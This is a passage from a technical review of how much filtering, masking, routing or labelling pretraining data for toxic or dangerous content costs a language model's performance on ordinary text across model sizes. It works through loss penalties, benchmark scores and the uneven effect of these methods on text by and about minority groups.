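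The two models perform differently despite having about the same overall loss. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word, the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 50.1%, and the three filtered models scored 48.5%, 43.9% and 34.9%. The small standard model scored 41.9%, seven points above the model trained with the strictest filter. LAMBADA passages come from novels, and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that books were the most toxic kind of text it examined, so the filter probably removed much of the web's fiction. But human ratings of the models' output for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt differed from those of the standard model by at most 4%.

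### How much of the penalty is on toxic text?

The decomposition into target and retained text can be worked through for the strictest filter. Let the target be documents scoring 0.5 or more, so that $q = 0.006$. The standard model's overall loss on C4 is 2.37 and its loss on the target is 2.62:

$$2.37 = 0.994 \times L_{\text{rest}} + 0.006 \times 2.62 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_{\text{rest}} = 2.37$$

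For the filtered model, take the overall loss as 2.62, the value of the 417-million-parameter model it roughly matches:

$$2.62 = 0.994 \times L_{\text{rest}} + 0.006 \times 3.52 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_{\text{rest}} = 2.61$$

The loss penalty is about 0.25 nats on text that the classifier considers more likely harmless than toxic, and 0.90 nats on toxic text. Toxic text makes up only 0.6% of documents, so it contributes $0.006 \times 0.90 = 0.005$ nats, or 2% of the overall penalty. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as average, and correcting for length raises the contribution to about 5%. At least nine tenths of the penalty still falls on the text considered more likely harmless.

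The filter removed much of that harmless text. It cut 78% of C4, not just the insults and threats a developer thinks of as the target. The documents it kept probably have a penalty below 0.17 nats, the figure for all documents scoring under 0.1.

A more precise filter could remove far less. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separated pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports on violence. In three web corpora, including C4, harmful pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of pages, and those discussing harm made up another 3.4% to 10.6%. On 491 pages labelled by experts, the Perspective API found only about half of the harmful ones, and a fifth of the pages it flagged were not harmful. A developer who uses it to catch most harmful pages has to set a low threshold, which also removes a lot of ordinary text.

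### Text by and about minority groups

Filtering raises loss more on some kinds of ordinary text than on others. Welbl and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds. The standard model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on the sentences about women.

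Among ethnic groups, the standard model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Filtering raised loss most on this text. It can therefore create new disadvantages as well as widen existing gaps.

Removing toxic documents can also widen the gap in loss between dialects. The standard model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English. African-American English appears in about 0.07% of C4 documents, which probably explains the initial gap. Every filter raised the loss more on the African-American English tweets than on the white-aligned ones.

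The likely cause is that toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to African-American English and to sentences that mention identities such as "gay", because such words are common in the abusive comments they were trained on. The filter therefore removes these documents at a higher rate. The error also distorts the evaluation of the filtered model. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that the Perspective API scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human annotators judged most of the highest-scoring outputs of strongly detoxified models harmless.

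None of this would show up in an average. If the loss on African-American English rose by a full nat, the overall loss on a test text containing 0.07% African-American English would rise by only 0.0007 nats.

Even a small gap on the affected text can be misleading, as Welbl and colleagues show for a related method that filters a model's output rather than its training data. Suppose the model writes a text, a classifier accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. If the classifier accepts at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of texts, the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

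$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.023 nats, even if every rejected text is about women. So a large loss gap is evidence of bias, but a small one is weak evidence against it.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with a different kind of intervention. They detoxified a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-2 medium, either by training it further on non-toxic comments or by steering its word choice during generation. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities, equivalent to loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats.

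They also compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest steering they tried. These numbers do not apply to filtered pretraining, because steering does far more damage than filtering and part of the increase came from testing on tweets after training on comments. However, filtered pretraining is still exposed to the cause they identify, which is toxicity labels that penalise dialect and identity words.

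### One blocklist at two sizes

Of the groups covered here, only Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, trained models of two sizes from scratch on filtered data and measured perplexity. For *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), they collected 366 gigabytes of web text and used two filters. One was a blocklist, which drops any document containing a word on a list of slurs and explicit terms.

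The other filter used a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on the unfiltered text. The researchers appended a hateful sentence to the opening of each document and measured the probability the model assigned to it. The filter removed documents for which this probability was high, since they probably expressed similar views. This removed another 3.7% of the data.

The test text was the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news sentences. The 355-million-parameter models each trained on about 283 billion tokens, or 800 per parameter, far more than compute-optimal training would use. Only the blocklist was tested at both sizes.

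| Parameters | Training data | Perplexity | Loss penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | Unfiltered | 73.12 | – |
| 128 million | Blocklist | 80.44 | 0.095 |
| 355 million | Unfiltered | 41.26 | – |
| 355 million | Blocklist | 46.68 | 0.123 |
| 355 million | Blocklist and likelihood filter | 43.49 | 0.053 |

The blocklist penalty is 0.028 nats larger at 355 million parameters than at 128 million. LAMBADA accuracy also fell more in the larger model, by 5.8 points compared with 2.8. This is only weak evidence that the penalty grows with scale, because likelihood-filtered models of the same size differed by almost as much. Ngo and colleagues also trained four 355-million-parameter models with a single hateful sentence each in the likelihood filter, and the perplexities of the five likelihood-filtered models ranged from 43.05 to 44.18, a spread of 0.026 nats. The two sizes may also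 have had different token budgets.

Oddly, in the last row, removing another 3.7% on top of the blocklisted documents gave a lower loss than removing the blocklisted documents alone. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that the likelihood filter leaves higher-quality text. But removing so little text seems unlikely to recover 0.07 nats, and the blocklist model is a single run that may have turned out badly. If so, the measured blocklist penalty at 355 million parameters is too high, and the penalty's apparent growth with model size could disappear.

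The researchers also repeated the test at 128 million parameters without the test sentences that contain a blocklisted word, about 2.3% of the total. The unfiltered model then had a perplexity of 85.69 and the blocklist model 94.31. The penalty of 0.096 nats is practically the same as before, so it falls on ordinary news sentences, not just toxic ones.

The perplexities look wrong in one respect. Dropping 2.3% of the sentences raised the unfiltered model's loss from 4.29 to 4.45 nats. By the decomposition, the dropped sentences would need a negative loss to explain this, which is impossible. The researchers must have dropped more text than that or scored the shortened test differently, so only comparisons within the same version of the test are safe.

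A filter aimed at hate speech probably makes news harder to predict largely because it also removes so much other text. Eleven human evaluators read a sample of what the likelihood filter would remove and labelled 9.4% of it harmful, 5.9% explanation or criticism of harmful views, and 83.2% harmless.

### Benchmark scores at 1.5 billion parameters

Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity thresholds in the most detail, training models of 1.5 billion parameters on about 185 billion tokens each. They measured question answering after fine-tuning rather than loss. They averaged scores across datasets from Wikipedia, the web, books, biomedicine and other fields, and reported changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

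| Documents kept by the toxicity filter | Change in question answering |
|---|---|
| 98% | +0.2% |
| 95% | −0.7% |
| 86% | −1.2% |
| 76% | −2.0% |
| 61% | −2.7% |

The decline is steady, but the number of documents removed cannot fully explain it. In the same experiments, a quality filter that removed the 27% of documents least like Wikipedia and books raised the average score by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered it by 2.0%. All the models trained for the same number of steps. Which documents are removed also matters, and the toxic ones in C4 were longer and better written than average.

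Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, and question answering improved by 1.7%. These documents presumably include many lists, advertisements and product pages, from which a model learns little.

They trained each of these models once, so differences of a few tenths of a percent could be noise. They also trained smaller models of 20 million parameters, but used them to study the age of the training data rather than toxicity. There, a one-year mismatch between pretraining text and test text lowered the large model's performance by 0.41 points on average and the small model's by 0.08. Larger models may be more sensitive to the composition of their training data in general, in which case a filter's penalty on benchmarks could grow with size too, but they tested toxicity filters at only one size.

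Most models go through further training before release, so a lower score or a higher loss after pretraining doesn't show the full effect of filtering. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models pretrained with varying amounts of toxic text and then detoxified by several techniques. The models that had seen toxic text produced more of it at first, but the techniques worked better on them. This advantage could reverse when the share of toxic text became too large. The result is an argument against filtering even where the loss penalty is zero, because loss on ordinary text doesn't measure how a model behaves after later training.

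### Continuing to train a finished model on clean text

Filtering from the start requires pretraining a new model. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on non-toxic text takes less compute. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a widely used version of this method for GPT-2, using about 150,000 non-toxic web documents.

In 2022 another group applied the method to five pretrained models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. They also tried a variant in which each model writes 100,000 texts and is then trained for three passes on the least toxic half. Perplexity on held-out pretraining text rose after the extra training. The table shows each model's perplexity before the extra training, and its average accuracy on nine tasks, including LAMBADA, before and after training on its own least toxic texts.

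| Parameters | Perplexity before | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 17.76 | 41.7 → 41.5 | 46.7 → 46.3 |
| 357 million | 13.18 | 54.1 → 53.0 | 50.0 → 49.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.18 | 63.9 → 63.2 | 54.3 → 54.4 |
| 8.3 billion | 7.86 | 73.9 → 71.6 | 60.0 → 59.1 |
| 530 billion | 6.27 | 76.9 → 71.8 | 64.6 → 62.6 |

The drop in accuracy on LAMBADA, the task closest to plain next-token prediction, grows from 0.2 points in the smallest model to 5.1 in the largest. Toxicity also falls less in larger models. After extra training on clean web documents, the average score of the most toxic output per prompt fell from 0.56 to 0.44 at 126 million parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.50 at 530 billion. At 1.3 billion parameters, training on clean web documents left LAMBADA accuracy unchanged (64.1% against 63.9%), so at that size the drop seems to depend on which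 clean text the model is trained on.

This trend comes from finetuning finished models on clean text, so it should not be read as the scaling trend for filtering. The models had already learned from the whole corpus, including the toxic pages and the harmless ones a filter would have discarded with them. Any penalty comes from the models drifting towards a small, uniform set of texts and forgetting some of the rest. The number of clean texts was also the same for every model size, whereas a pretraining corpus grows with the model and a filter removes a share of it. A 530-billion-parameter model has learned much more than a smaller one, so a few hundred steps on narrow text can disturb more of what it knows.

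Ngo and colleagues trained one model from scratch on likelihood-filtered text, and continued training their 355-million-parameter blocklist model on the same text for 30,000 steps, about 8% more training. The continued model's perplexity on news sentences rose from 46.68 to 47.65, while the model trained from scratch reached 43.49. The continued model kept the blocklist's penalty and added 0.02 nats, so the penalty from one method doesn't predict the penalty from the other.

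### Comparing the penalties

The table shows results for models trained on filtered text from the start. The results from Welbl and colleagues are on WikiText, the closest counterpart to the news sentences Ngo and colleagues used.

| Study | Parameters | Documents removed | Test | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | 128 million | Blocklist | News sentences | 0.10 nats |
| Ngo and colleagues | 355 million | Blocklist | News sentences | 0.12 nats |
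| Ngo and colleagues | 355 million | Blocklist and a further 3.7% | News sentences | 0.05 nats |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 15% | Wikipedia | 0.06 nats |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 43% | Wikipedia | 0.10 nats |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 78% | Wikipedia | 0.27 nats |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 2% to 39% | Question answering | +0.2% to −2.7% in score |

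Rows of the table from different studies cannot be compared. The penalty seems to halve between the blocklist at 355 million parameters and the mildest filter at 1.4 billion, but the filter, the training corpus and the test text also changed. Using the same threshold would not make the studies comparable. Longpre and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both scored C4 with the Perspective API, yet a threshold of 0.5 removes 24% of documents in the first study and would remove 0.6% in the second. Some of the difference arises because Longpre and colleagues kept pages with blocklisted words, and the two groups may also have scored long documents differently.

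In the 1.4-billion-parameter rows, only the threshold changes, and the penalty rises more than fourfold from the mildest filter to the strictest. Measuring any effect of model size would require holding the threshold fixed. Welbl and colleagues also had a standard model with 417 million parameters, and three filtered runs at that size would have given a trend.

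## What does masking the loss on selected tokens cost between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters?

Unlike the toxicity studies, Rathi and Radford applied the same filters at several model sizes and trained a standard model at each size for comparison. They trained compute-optimal models with 61, 113, 224, 521, 1,030 and 1,816 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The filters were document filtering, loss masking and token removal.

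The target was medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon, which models this small barely acquire. "Medical" covered symptoms and treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical biochemistry.

### What the model reads under each token method

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The museum closed in 1918 after its founder died of influenza, and it reopened two years later", and a classifier flags "died of influenza". Both token methods then minimise the same loss:

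$$L = -\sum_i (1-m_i)\,\ln p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_{i-1})$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, so flagged tokens add nothing to the loss. The symbol $\tilde{x}$ stands for the tokens the model reads, which are the only difference between the two methods.

Under loss masking, the model reads the original sentence. Training never corrects its prediction of "influenza", but it does correct its prediction of "reopened". That correction adjusts whatever the model used to make the prediction, possibly including its internal representation of "influenza". The model can therefore learn what tends to follow the word without learning to produce it.

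Under token removal, the model's input is "after its founder", a placeholder for each flagged token, and then "and it reopened". The placeholders show how many tokens are missing but not what they were, so the model learns nothing about influenza from the sentence.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models trained with masking and with removal on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the standard model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with removal needed roughly four times as many tokens as the one trained with masking, so a model does seem to gain some knowledge from reading masked text.

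### How tokens get their labels

To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it sat next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs less compute. It reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to malware.

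Running the 224-million-parameter classifier over the training text takes at least 4% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and more compute than training the 61-million-parameter one.

About 77% of documents in the corpus contain medical tokens. The document classifier flags 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those are medical. Document filtering therefore discards about one non-medical token for each medical token it removes, and it misses the medical tokens in the documents it keeps.

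### The intended loss on medical text

Document filtering slowed the largest model about 30-fold on medical papers, compared with 7,000-fold for token removal. Compute grows with the square of model size in compute-optimal training, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicts medical papers about as well as a standard model with 330 million parameters. The one trained with token removal would match a standard model with about 22 million.

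These slowdowns are the aim of the filter, not its cost, and they rise with scale. Suppose the standard models follow $L_b = a_b C^{-\beta_b}$ and the filtered models $L_f = a_f C^{-\beta_f}$, where $C$ is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute $C_b$ at which a standard model matches a filtered model trained with $C_f$:

$$\frac{C_b}{C_f} = \left(\frac{a_b}{a_f}\right)^{1/\beta_b} C_f^{\,\beta_f/\beta_b - 1}$$

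Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' loss on medical text falls more slowly with compute, so $\beta_f < \beta_b$. The exponent on $C_f$ is then negative, so the ratio falls as models grow and its inverse, the slowdown, increases.

The same formula applies to retained text. If the two curves have the same exponent on this text, the compute-equivalent penalty is the same at every model size. The penalty grows with model size only if the filtered models' curve is flatter.

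### The penalty on biology, physics and philosophy

Rathi and Radford use two retained test sets, one of biology preprints, which are close to medicine, and one of physics, mathematics and philosophy papers, which are far from it. They removed medical documents and then individual medical tokens from both sets, so a higher loss on either should come from worse predictions of non-medical words, not from medical terms that the model was never meant to predict.

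They plot the loss on both kinds of text at every size, but they give no figures and don't say whether the gap to the standard model narrows. They do say that, for the same medical loss, token filtering has a lower loss on retained text than document filtering. They mention a flatter curve only for medical text. They would probably have said so if the curves for biology or physics had also been clearly flatter, which suggests that the compute-equivalent penalty is roughly constant or shrinking. This is weak evidence, since a slow change would be hard to see in the plot.

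A rough calculation can estimate the penalty to expect on far text. Loss masking doesn't change which tokens the model reads, so the standard and masked models see the same harmless text. Suppose that 15% of tokens are medical and that the classifier flags 20%, including all the medical ones. (Rathi and Radford fixed the flagged share at 20% when they compared classifiers.) The masked model then computes the loss on 80 of every 100 tokens, and 5 of the 20 it skips are harmless.

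If medical text doesn't help a model predict physics papers, the masked model has lost 5 of 85 useful tokens, or 6%. If medical text is as useful as any other text, the model has lost 20 of 100 useful tokens, or 20%. The compute-equivalent penalty on text far from medicine should therefore lie between 6% and 20%. At the upper end, a masked model with 1.8 billion parameters would perform like a standard one with 1.6 billion.

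This range is the same at every model size because the classifier always flags the same share of tokens. The gap in nats would still shrink slowly as the loss curve flattens.

The range probably doesn't hold for biology. The harmless tokens that the classifier flags by mistake are mostly those closest to medicine, and the definition of "medical" includes fields that biologists also work in, such as immunology and neurology. Token removal could do more damage to biology than masking, because a biology paper that mentions an infection would contain words that hardly ever appeared in the model's training input.

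### What aggressive filtering costs

To see how the penalty depends on the threshold, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered 3% to 50% of all tokens, using either the token classifier or the document classifier. Across this range, token filtering could reach the same medical loss as document filtering with a lower loss on biology.

The penalty must be large at the high end of that sweep. If 15% of tokens are medical, as before, a filter that masks half of all tokens also masks 35 of every 85 harmless ones. The model then trains on only 59% of the harmless tokens it processes, so the penalty on ordinary text would be at least 41% of compute.

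Rathi and Radford also trained series of models, up to 521 million parameters, with loss masking at different thresholds. More aggressive filters brought the models closer to the goal of high medical loss and low non-medical loss, given enough scale, but raised the loss on retained text across the board. They attribute the improvement at scale to the filter removing nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, which leaves enough for a large model to learn ordinary skills.

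This is an argument that a large model can tolerate the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty narrows. A filter that always removes half of the tokens would lose about the same share of compute at every scale, even if the gap in nats became small.

A more accurate classifier is a more promising way to lower the loss penalty. When Rathi and Radford fixed the share of filtered tokens at 20% and varied only the classifier, the more accurate ones reached the desired combination at smaller model sizes. When they randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective on medical text.

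Masking for only part of the training run would also reduce the penalty, but starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

### Multiple-choice scores at 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford point out that loss is a slightly unfair test of loss masking, because masking acts directly on the loss. They therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice questions, after briefly training them further on about 122,000 questions in the same format. The smaller models were too weak for these tests to show any difference.

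The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not affect scores in other sciences or non-science subjects. Models trained with document filtering scored equally well on the subjects meant to be kept but retained more medical knowledge.

The lack of any drop outside biology is encouraging, but there could still be a real loss penalty. MMLU has only a few hundred biology questions, so a difference of two or three points could be chance, and a compute penalty of 10% would probably change the scores of a model this small by less than that. In a test of about 3,000 general instructions, filtering very slightly lowered the quality of the answers, though Rathi and Radford used only one random seed.

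They also warn that the trend on medical text may reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the classifier, or from a handful of examples in its prompt, so filtering could become less effective beyond some size. They call this "U-shaped" scaling and recommend experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. If that happened, filtering would give less protection for the same loss penalty on ordinary text.

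### Masking toxic text in a 1-billion-parameter model

A model trained with loss masking still learns something from text it only reads. Rathi and Radford treat this as a weakness, but it can also be the goal. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that recognises toxic language without producing it. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced about 5% of the original text with Reddit posts that OLMo's toxicity filter had rejected.

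A classifier sorted the sentences in these posts into non-toxic, possibly toxic and definitely toxic. In one version, training computed no loss on the possibly toxic and definitely toxic sentences. Another version used unlikelihood training on only the definitely toxic sentences. Wang and colleagues ran each version three times. The last column gives the loss penalty relative to standard training on the same posts.

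| Treatment of the Reddit posts | Perplexity on OLMo's usual text | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text | Penalty on Reddit text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss on everything | 10.83 | 17.41 | – |
| Loss masking | 10.82 | 17.14 | −0.016 |
| Unlikelihood training | 10.83 | 17.91 | +0.028 |
| Toxic sentences left out | 10.82 | 17.19 | −0.013 |

None of the methods changed perplexity on OLMo's usual text by more than the noise of about 0.03. On non-toxic Reddit text, masking did slightly better than standard training, probably because standard training pulls the model towards toxic posts, which doesn't help when the test contains only non-toxic ones. Masking the toxic sentences did about as well as removing them, so the masked text neither helped nor hurt the prediction of ordinary posts.

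Unlikelihood training was the only method with a clear penalty. It discourages words that also occur in harmless posts. When Wang and colleagues also applied it to the possibly toxic sentences, performance got slightly worse.

These are the most precise loss figures for masking toxic text, but they are weak evidence about pretraining from scratch. The model had already completed 737 of its 738 checkpoints, and masking affected only about 115 million tokens, so a penalty that builds up over a full training run would not have had time to appear. The figures also cover only one model size.

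A smaller experiment suggests that masking can reduce what a model learns about the subject of the masked words. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short texts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The model answered 20.8% of questions about these authors fully correctly and mentioned a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 28.2% and 34% for a model trained on every token.

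### Storing the knowledge in a part that can be deleted

Masking and removal keep the model from learning the target text. The gradient masking of Shilov and colleagues instead confines that learning to parameters that the developer later deletes. This also raises the loss on retained text, because the rest of the network learns less from the target text and the deleted parameters may have helped predict retained text.

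*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the parameters. The model still reads and predicts all the text, but gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the example, so that target text changes only the chosen part of the network.

Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of their largest language model, which has 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.93 to 4.86, which would make the model useless. After 32 steps of further training on web text and a brief attempt to restore the virology knowledge, that loss was 2.96. The remaining gap was 0.032 nats on web text and 0.182 on virology text.

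The 0.032 figure probably understates the loss penalty. It compares the model with itself before the deletion, not with a standard model, so it leaves out any harm that routing did during training. When Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, loss on retained text rose in proportion to the amount of text they routed.

Selective gradient masking, the variant by Shilov and colleagues, has a penalty of 5% on general topics in the Wikipedia experiment, much smaller than that of the original method by Cloud and colleagues. The original method ended the same training run with losses that a model trained on filtered data reached after a fifth of the run. It blocks gradients at points inside the network where this also disrupts the learning of other parameters. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

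Much of that 5% may come from lost training text, since the kept parameters learned almost nothing from the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The network loses very little capacity because Shilov and colleagues reserved only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer.

They measured the penalty on retained text at this one size. Their scaling result is about the target text, which was Spanish, and comes from models of 8 to 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories. When some Spanish text was left unlabelled, less of what it taught ended up in the kept parameters as the models grew. On the English text, the 64-million-parameter model finished at about the loss that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 80% of its run.

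### Filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The clearest statement about retained text across model sizes comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which uses a later version of the same idea. The method adds a small module to each layer of a model for each sensitive topic: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. Text on a topic always updates its module but updates the rest of the network only half the time. A developer can then switch off modules for users who should not have that knowledge.

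For comparison, Roland and colleagues also trained standard models and models on filtered data at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, all compute-optimal. They report a compute ratio, which is 1 minus the compute-equivalent penalty. At 800 million parameters, filtering had a ratio of 0.99 on general text, a penalty of 1%. As the models grew, the filtered ones performed consistently on general text and on virology, the one sensitive topic this filter left in, but fell further behind on the topics it removed. The models with modules followed the same pattern.

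The penalty on retained text stayed small and roughly flat over a hundredfold increase in parameters, while the intended effect grew. But the filter had little to remove, since the sensitive text amounted to only 1% of the general text. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

Their ratio may also understate the penalty because they read the equivalent compute off the standard model's own training curve instead of training smaller standard models. Loss usually drops quickly near the end of a run, so a clearly worse model can seem only a few steps behind.

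The share of text that the filter targets seems to matter more than model size. In an experiment with 26-million-parameter models and children's stories, Roland and colleagues targeted four of 48 topics. On the other topics, filtering had a ratio of 0.96 and the modules 0.94. When the target made up 20% of the text, the modules' ratio on the rest was about 0.88. This 12% penalty is within the 6% to 20% range estimated above for loss masking, though the methods and training text differ.

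## What does labelling text cost in models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters?

Labelling text instead of filtering it keeps every token, so the loss can't rise because harmless text was removed. Labels can still raise the loss by taking up part of the token budget, and a model that has learned to rely on them may predict worse when they are missing. Gao and colleagues trained labelled and standard models at four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They report perplexity at only one of those sizes, so most of the evidence on scale is benchmark scores.

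### Web domains instead of "good" and "bad"

For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The last 10%, called the cooldown, uses fresh documents without that line. The learning-rate schedule and the optimizer's internal state carry over, so the cooldown is part of the same run rather than a separate round of fine-tuning.

Domain labels should cause a smaller loss penalty than the "good" and "bad" tokens in the 124-million-parameter models. A domain label appears only once per document, so a 10-token label on a 1,000-token document would use 1% of the training tokens, compared with almost 5% for sentence labels. Gao and colleagues' model also never learns to predict labels, so it avoids the extra loss that the small model probably had from expecting a label after every sentence. They chose not to train the model to predict labels because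 doing so slightly lowered benchmark scores in their early experiments.

A domain is also more informative than "good", since it gives clues about subject, style and reliability, and it still works as a safety label. When Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test, starting each text with en.wikipedia.org lowered the toxicity of both the standard and the labelled model. The reduction was larger for the labelled model, even though it had been through a cooldown.

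### The perplexity gap at 1.6 billion parameters

The main experiment compares four models of 1.6 billion parameters. Each model's score is its average over ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples before each question. The model in the third row trained on the 70% of a 250-billion-token pool that a quality classifier rated highest.

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | Average score |
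|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 13.2 | 2.580 | 55.7 |
| Labelled, with cooldown | 160 billion | 13.3 | 2.588 | 56.7 |
| Standard, selected text | 160 billion | 13.3 | 2.588 | 56.0 |
| Standard | 240 billion | 12.9 | 2.557 | 56.7 |

The labelled model's loss penalty is $\ln(13.3/13.2) = 0.0076$ nats. For comparison, training the standard model on 50% more tokens lowers its loss by $\ln(13.2/12.9) = 0.023$ nats. If loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the token count, its slope is $0.023/\ln 1.5 = 0.057$, and the standard model would match the labelled one with

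$$D = 160 \times e^{-0.0076/0.057} \approx 140 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The loss penalty is equivalent to training on about 12% fewer tokens, and so with about 12% less compute, since the model size is fixed. But the labelled model's average score matches that of the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, which is 50% more data than the labelled model was trained on.

The 12% is very uncertain because Gao and colleagues round perplexity to one decimal. The reported 13.2 could be anything from 13.15 to 13.25, and the 13.3 anything from 13.25 to 13.35. At one extreme, both models have a perplexity of 13.25 and there is no penalty. At the other, the gap is $\ln(13.35/13.15) = 0.015$ nats, which equals 23% of the tokens on the same slope. If the 12.9 is also really 12.95, the slope is flatter and the penalty reaches about a third of the tokens, which would be fairly serious.

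The tokens taken up by labels can explain little of the gap. Losing 1% of the tokens would raise the loss by about 0.0006 nats, less than a tenth of the measured difference. If the gap is real, most of it probably comes from training on labelled text and then predicting without labels.

The conversion from loss to compute also depends on how many tokens per parameter the model was trained on. This model was trained on 100, nearly four times the ratio that Korbak and colleagues used as compute-optimal. Extra tokens lower the loss only slowly at that ratio, so the same 0.0076 nats would probably equal a smaller share of compute in a compute-optimal model.

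Gao and colleagues do not specify the validation text, which was presumably held-out web text without labels. If so, the selected-text model is at a disadvantage on it, since its training text differs from ordinary web pages. It has the same perplexity as the labelled model, but its average score is 0.7 points lower.

### Benchmark scores by model size

The full results by size list only the ten benchmark scores and their average, so the experiments at the other sizes don't show whether the loss penalty changes with scale. The last column below gives the change on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

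| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard | Labelled | Gain | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 |

The average gain is positive at every size, and it was also positive when Gao and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on two other web collections, by 1.1 points on C4 and 0.8 on RefinedWeb. Labels therefore seem to help a little in this setup. Gao and colleagues also say that models with billions of parameters gain more than the smallest one, though they caution about noise. That claim depends on a single low value at 600 million parameters, and the gain does not grow above 1.6 billion.

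The noise estimate comes from taking the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model after 90% of its training and finishing the run three times on different text. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the three runs share 90% of their training, this probably understates the difference between two runs from scratch.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. The average covers roughly 10,000 questions, and if two models disagree on 15% of them (an assumed figure), the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.4 points. A gain of 1.0 points would then be fairly reliable, 0.6 doubtful and 0.2 indistinguishable from zero.

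The 8-billion-parameter model is also hard to compare with the others. Training was unstable at that size, so Gao and colleagues used a sixth of the learning rate and half the tokens. Its cooldown took up 12.5% of the run. Its gain comes from four benchmarks, while scores on the other six fell.

HellaSwag is probably the benchmark closest to plain next-token prediction. In the standard 1.6-billion-parameter run, its score rose almost steadily from 48.7 after 16 billion tokens to 66.7 after 160 billion, so it seems to track how well a model predicts text. The labelled models scored lower at three of the four sizes, which would fit a small loss penalty at those sizes too. But the differences show no trend with size, and one or two points on 1,000 questions could be chance.

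Gao and colleagues also tracked scores through training. The labelled model led by 0.3 points at 32 billion tokens, 0.3 at 80 billion, 1.0 at 96 billion and 1.5 at 144 billion, and its lead then fell to 1.0 by the end. These scores may not mean that the benefit grows with the token budget.

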